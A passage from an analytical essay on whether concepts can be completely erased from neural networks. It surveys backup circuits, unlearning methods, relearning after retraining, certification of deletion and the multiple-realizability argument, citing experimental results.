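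| | Genes | Brains | Networks with fixed weights | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale | Immediate, or up to hundreds of generations | Minutes to months | One forward pass | A few to thousands of training steps |
| Trigger | None, a missing protein, decaying mRNA or selection | Changed activity, or practice | Changed inputs to later components | Error on the retraining data |
| Source of the backup | Related genes, other pathways or new mutations | Surviving circuits, other systems or new strategies | Components and information already present | Traces in the weights, or the retraining data |
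| What counts as recovery | Normal growth or health | Performance of a task | The score of the right answer | Accuracy on the erased material |
| A lasting loss | 32% of slow-growing yeast strains did not compensate in about 400 generations | Henry Molaison never regained the ability to form lasting memories of events | Heads that copy from the previous token seem to have no backup | Distilled clause networks never recovered the clause from data on other clauses |

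An organism can recover the function of a deleted gene without recovering the gene itself. Yeast without RPL6B grew better after it gained extra copies of RPL6A, since any protein that does the same job is good enough. By contrast, erasing a stranger's birthday from a network removes a specific piece of information, which another part of the network can replace only if it also encodes the date. The zebra finches that lost Nif did recover specific information, their own songs, but only because the circuit that stored the songs had survived. Their recovery is therefore a reason to expect a concept to return when an edit has missed part of it.

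Evolution also selects for survival after damage. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) attributes the brain's redundancy to this selection. Ordinary training only reduces the intact network's error, so it does not reward surviving an ablation. Engineers who want circuits that reroute around damage have to train for it. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) describes a system that learned to assemble and repair circuits during a long earlier training phase, which the paper compares to evolution.

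Repair can still appear without selection for it. In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, simulated neural tissue grew back after experimenters killed half of it and again computed the right logical function, although it was neither evolved nor programmed to repair itself. But the rules that grew the tissue were still running. A language model with fixed weights has no such process, and the response of its backup heads leaves no lasting change. Retraining provides a repair process, but a person has to start it and choose the data, which may contain the erased concept.

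The argument from biology therefore fails as a proof. Its most useful lesson is that researchers can remove a function that has a backup by finding the backup and disabling it too. When zebrafish researchers knocked down bag2 in fish without bag3, the severe defects returned.

### The argument from principle

The other argument makes no appeal to biology. It has four premises:

1. A network holds useful concepts in many places.
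2. An edit reaches only the places its designer finds.
3. What the model keeps overlaps with the concept or implies it.
4. Further training rebuilds the concept from what is left.

If all four premises always held, every edit would either miss part of the concept or destroy something the engineer wanted to keep, and retraining would undo the edit.

### Premise 1: many places

The premise is that generative models distribute concepts over many pathways. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives this as a reason why removing Harry Potter as a concept raises difficulties that removing the books does not. For single facts, the best evidence comes from the experiments on degenerate knowledge neurons, in which the right answer kept most of its probability until the experimenters suppressed the last group of neurons.

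However, the number of places that encode a concept is a poor measure of how hard it is to remove. If ten copies lie along one direction in a layer, a single projection deletes them all. How widely a concept is spread also depends on how the model learned it. Selective gradient masking confined much of a model's biology knowledge to one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer, so the premise applies only to networks trained in the ordinary way.

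Defenders can correctly reply that most engineers have to work with models that were not built for removal, and that copies of the concept in other layers or in non-linear codes survive a single projection. But these copies prevent removal only if the engineer can't find them.

### Premise 2: only what the designer finds

Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until the primary one is gone. Suppose three heads are known to carry a behaviour. A fourth head might interact with any one of them, with any pair or with all three, which makes seven possible interactions, and each additional known head roughly doubles the number. Gong and colleagues also proved that an engineer doesn't have to measure these interactions separately, because the change in the fourth head's effect once all three known heads are gone equals the sum of all seven.

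The search therefore grows only linearly with the number of candidates. When the team added the heads it found to the known circuit in GPT-2 small, a measure of the circuit's incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained. The search also works only if the engineer already knows the primary components.

The premise is false for edits that don't depend on locating anything in the weights. LEACE uses labelled examples to find the directions that covary with the concept, however many neurons carry it. Distillation into a randomly initialised network discards all the old weights, wherever in them the concept was stored. These methods require the designer to recognise the concept in data, which is often easier than finding it in a network. For example, a biologist can label a paper on viruses without knowing which neurons respond to it.

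Recognising a concept in the data is also imperfect, because filters miss passages and a sample never covers every input. A defensible version of the premise is that an edit reaches only what its designer can locate in the weights or recognise in the data. This doesn't guarantee that the edit misses something, because the designer may find everything relevant to a narrow concept.

### Premise 3: what stays behind

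*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) illustrates both parts of this premise with image generators edited to remove the concept of a horse. One method stopped the model from drawing a horse on request, but the model still drew one when the prompt mentioned a jockey, a saddle or a racetrack. Another method prevented this but spoiled pictures of similar animals, such as donkeys and zebras.

Removing horses also degrades the model's handling of donkeys because the two representations overlap. Language models have the same problem with people and other entities. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that if the representations of two entities point in similar directions, an update that changes one also shifts the other.

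Samanta and colleagues prove how severe the conflict is for linear edits. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the directions of a wanted feature A and an unwanted feature B, each of length 1. Let a be the distance by which the edit displaces A's direction, b the length that remains of B's, and s the most by which the edit may stretch any vector. Then

a + |ρ|b ≥ 1 − s√(1 − ρ²)

If ρ = 0.99 and s = 2, the right-hand side is 0.72, so an edit that completely removes B has to displace A by at least 72% of its length. If ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is negative and there is no conflict. Whether there is a conflict therefore depends on how closely the directions align. When Samanta and colleagues let 1,200 small networks learn their own directions, A and B ended up almost opposite in 5% of the runs where they occurred independently. The share was 48% at the strongest setting of a control that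 kept A and B from occurring together, although this control also changed how often each feature occurred.

Overlap also affects dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate applications. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests to a small Qwen model by 91.4%. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Where that accuracy fell substantially, as with a Granite model, general knowledge fell too.

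The jockey is a different problem, because a racing scene implies a horse however the model represents either. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a standard that takes implication into account. Let K be the set of facts the model knows, U the facts that the edit removes and R a set of rules of inference. The edit deeply unlearns a fact C if

C ∉ Ω(K − U, R)

where Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings fails this test if it still knows that Arthur is the father of both.

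Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured how much neighbouring knowledge a model loses when unlearning meets this standard. For each of two models, they chose 100 target facts about Harry Potter characters and searched the model for chains of other facts that implied the targets. They then unlearned the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, or the targets with a "minimum cut". The cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain the search found, and a fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it. The table shows the results for gradient ascent. The score for broken chains is 0 if the chains are as strong as before and 1 if all are broken. The other columns show the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answers as it did before.

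| Facts unlearned | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: neighbours kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Unlearning the targets alone broke most of Qwen's chains, so an edit to one fact spreads to related ones. Gemma's perfect score is misleading because a model that gets every question wrong counts as having broken every chain, and this one also scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many of Gemma's chains usable, and it can break only the chains that the search finds. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search missed more chains for the additional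 targets.

Some of the overlap comes from how a network learned its features, and removing medical knowledge by token filtering only slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology. Implication is harder to avoid, since even a model never trained on horses could infer a horse from a jockey. But if the edited model only has to match that model, knowledge that both can infer doesn't count against the edit. Such inference is a problem only when the goal is to make the model unable to produce the answer at all, as it would be with weapons.

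### Premise 4: rebuilding by training

Relearning supports this premise only if an edited model recovers the concept faster than a never-trained one, or recovers it from data that don't contain it. Researchers have observed both. Llama 3 8B recovered erased dates after retraining on other dates, and clause networks recovered a clause after retraining on other clauses.

Matching a never-trained model's answers does not prevent this. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that two models that behave identically can give different answers after a single training step. Suppose a never-trained model represents two pictures as (1, 0) and (0, 1), while an edited model represents both as the single number 1. Each model adds up its numbers, so both output 1 for each picture. One step of training on the first picture, applied only to the output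 weights, lowers that picture's output to 0.9 in both models. In the never-trained model, the second picture's output stays at 1 because the two pictures use different weights. In the edited model, it also falls to 0.9 because both pictures use the same weight.

Logicians have a similar question about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* discusses the recovery postulate, by which someone who gives up a belief and then readopts it regains all their original beliefs. For example, if someone who believes that Ginny is Ron's sister gives up the belief that Ron has a sibling, they must give up the belief about Ginny too. But they may keep one of its consequences, "if Ron has a sibling, Ginny is his sister". If they then learn that Ron has a sibling, they regain the belief about Ginny. The postulate holds in the dominant theory, where a person's beliefs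 include all their logical consequences, but fails in models that start from a base of separate beliefs, because the conditional need not be in the base.

The leftover conditional acts like the traces that gradient ascent left in the clause networks. The distilled networks had no such traces and never recovered the clause. In the networks of Samanta and colleagues, training the other outputs even shrank what remained of the erased feature. Further training therefore rebuilds a concept only if the edit left something to build on and the new data push the weights toward rebuilding it. The premise describes most unlearning methods well, but it doesn't hold for all of them.

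### Four claims about impossibility

People who call complete removal impossible may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No edit removes the concept | False |
| No edit removes it without other loss | True if what must stay depends on the concept; otherwise false in principle |
| No removal can be certified | False in simple cases; open for concepts in large language models |
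| No removal survives further training | True if the new data teach the concept; otherwise false in small networks and open for knowledge from a large model's original training |

The claim that no edit works is easy to refute. For activations, a lemma in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that perfect erasure is achievable if there are more possible representations than concept values, however closely the representations and the concept are related. For weights, an edit may change all of them, so replacing them with those of an untrained model counts as an edit.

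The claim that perfect erasure also removes useful information depends on what the user needs to keep. The user may not need any of the other information it destroys. But if the concept is correlated with the task, as gender can be with profession, no method can erase the concept perfectly without losing some information that is useful for the task.

Existing unlearning methods damage a model's features more than they have to. Dolgova and colleagues used eight methods to remove the influence of a fifth of an image classifier's training images. They then froze each model's features and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. A model retrained without the images reached 90.3% accuracy, while seven of the edited models reached between 75.5% and 85.6%. The eighth matched the unedited original at 89.7%, and its features had hardly changed.

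They also prove that matching a model never trained on the deleted examples can require learning something new. In their construction, a shortcut always gives the right label. The product of two signs also gives the right label in the examples to keep, but gives the opposite label in the few examples to delete. The signs in those few are larger, so the two groups cancel out over the whole data set and the network learns only the shortcut. A new network trained without the deleted examples, however few they are, relies on the product, and the shortcut becomes negligible. One common unlearning method, which trains on random labels for the unwanted examples, never reaches that balance. If 1% of the data is to be deleted, the shortcut remains about 50 times as strong as the product. Gradient ascent reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining from scratch.

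Certification has a precise meaning when the target is a set of training examples. Let A(D) be the model that training on data D produces, M the examples to remove and U the unlearning method. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) gives the usual definition, which requires that for every set T of possible models

Pr[U(A(D), M) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D − M) ∈ T] + δ

In words, no property may be much more likely in the edited model than in one that never saw the examples. The definition also covers relearning, because T can be the set of models that regain a concept within 100 training steps. If a model that never saw the examples has a 20% chance of regaining the concept in that time, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the edited model's chance is at most 22.1%. A certificate would therefore also settle the claim about further training, which cannot be settled by showing that the two models' outputs match.

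Engineers obtain such certificates by adding enough random noise to the training loss or the weights to mask any remaining influence of the deleted examples. It is hard to prove how much noise is enough. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), the main frameworks assume that training has a unique best solution, or at least settles into a unique distribution of solutions, and this assumption may not hold for complex models. Deep networks are degenerate, meaning that many weight settings compute nearly the same function, which makes removal harder to certify even where it is no harder to achieve.

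A certificate also covers only the listed examples. If an engineer certifiably deletes the Harry Potter novels but leaves the fan sites, the model will still be able to identify Harry Potter. Testing for the concept directly doesn't prove that it is gone. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) calls verification under arbitrary inputs impractical and checks narrower conditions instead. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows that changing the final decoding step can suppress a model's outputs without reducing the information in its hidden representations.

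*SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping knowledge out of models, concludes that no formal guarantee shows that forgetting in large language models is genuine. Some researchers object to defining unlearning by comparison with a retrained model because retraining takes too much compute. *Position* (2026), which criticizes loose use of the word "unlearning", replies that a goal can be hard to reach and still be the right goal. It argues that researchers who can't retrain should justify a substitute baseline or make a weaker claim, such as that the model doesn't disclose the content. That seems right, since an easier test would not answer the original question.

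The claim about further training is trivially true if the new data teach the concept, because even a model that never had the concept could learn it from those data. If the standard is instead a model never trained on the concept, the claim is false for small networks, where UNDO at its strongest setting matched retraining on perfectly filtered data. It is an open question whether any practical edit can remove what a large model learned in its original training as thoroughly.

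### The multiple-realizability argument

The strongest version of the pessimistic view borrows a thesis from the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that creatures with very different physical make-ups can share a psychological state such as pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* states the general claim that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single psychological kind.

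Some AI safety researchers say the same of computations in neural networks. Their evidence includes the Hydra effect, in which a Chinchilla model compensated for the ablation of whole layers. They conclude that a network's behaviour doesn't belong to particular layers and that networks can produce it in several ways, so interventions on parts will fail. They take this as a sign of general limits to making AI safe by explaining networks in terms of their components. Applied to erasure, their argument implies that when an engineer deletes one realization of a concept, another can take its place.

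The argument doesn't justify its step from possible realizations to ones that exist in a given system. An octopus may be able to feel pain through a different nervous system, but that doesn't give a human patient under anaesthetic another way to feel it. Similarly, the backup heads in GPT-2 can copy a name because they already exist and the name is still in the prompt.

Philosophers have also questioned how far the thesis extends. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that a function restricts what can perform it, which makes Putnam's bet less promising than it first seemed. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* adds that flexibility shrinks as the description becomes more exact. Many objects can be corkscrews, but far fewer can be a moulded plastic corkscrew of a particular shape. Similarly, many mechanisms in a language model can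 produce a plausible date, but only those that contain a particular stranger's date of birth can produce that one.

Erasure also doesn't have to remove one realization at a time. If erasure is perfect, no mechanism can recover the concept from X' alone, and some useful settings of the weights contain no realization of the withheld knowledge, as in a model never trained on it. The argument is still a good warning against trusting the ablation of a few known parts. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* argues that, in neuroscience, studying mechanisms remains important even though diverse mechanisms can carry out a computation. Engineers also need to study the mechanisms in a network to find the backups.

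### Four hard cases

The birth year of an invented novelist is the easiest concept to remove completely, because no other fact implies it and the rest of the model doesn't depend on it. If only one document contains the year, deleting that document's influence deletes the fact, so a certificate that the example was removed also certifies that the concept was removed. Two of the three methods that Deeb and Roger tested came close to removing invented birth years completely, since retraining recovered little of them.

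Removing everything about the novelist is harder, because the engineer has to list every fact in which she appears, and her sister's biography may reveal her surname. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) goes further and proposes removing facts in general while preserving logic. Its analysis assumes the updates that weaken factual recall hardly affect reasoning. This is plausible for an arbitrary year but less so for facts that people reason with constantly.

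Whether grammatical gender can be completely removed depends on what the engineer wants to keep. If a search engine uses a fixed table of vectors for French nouns, an engineer can erase gender from the table and prove that it is gone. This loses at most one bit of information per noun, because each noun is either masculine or feminine. A model that writes French, however, has to choose between "le" and "la", and a reader can recover a noun's gender from its article. The model computes the article from its internal representations, so those representations must carry the gender, and removing it completely would prevent the model from writing correct French. The closest measurement comes from scrubbing part of speech, which more than doubled the prediction loss of every model tested.

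Suppose next that the target is a method that a competent scientist could work out from textbooks. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes an experiment that fits this case. An experimenter would remove a result along with its "forget-closure", meaning every statement and paraphrase of it, the lemmas that lead to it and the chains of reasoning that reconstruct it. The model would then try to derive the result again from basic axioms and tools. In one example, the result is a well-known string-search algorithm, and hidden tests could check the model's program. Yang hopes the model will succeed because he wants to find out whether AI can make discoveries, but an engineer who has removed a dangerous method would want the model to fail.

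If the model succeeds, the edit may still have deleted every trace of the method, because the model could work it out as a scientist who knows the field but never read the paper might. The rules of inference, R, in the definition of deep unlearning determine how much more the engineer has to remove. A model that reasons better can draw more conclusions from the same facts, so the closure grows, and an edit that was deep enough for one model may be too shallow for its successor. Eventually the closure includes general science that the engineer wanted to keep, so the engineer can remove the stored method but may be unable to remove the model's ability to find it again without a serious loss.

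Negation is the extreme case. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether models can reconstruct erased facts using standard patterns of inference, including modus tollens (if p implies q, and q is false, then p is false). A model without negation could not follow that pattern or interpret "the patient is not allergic to penicillin". Deleting the word and every neuron that responds to it would not be enough, because "not p" means the same as "p leads to a contradiction". Any model that can process "if" and recognise a contradiction could therefore express negation again. An engineer would also have to remove one of those abilities, even if the network stored negation in one place.
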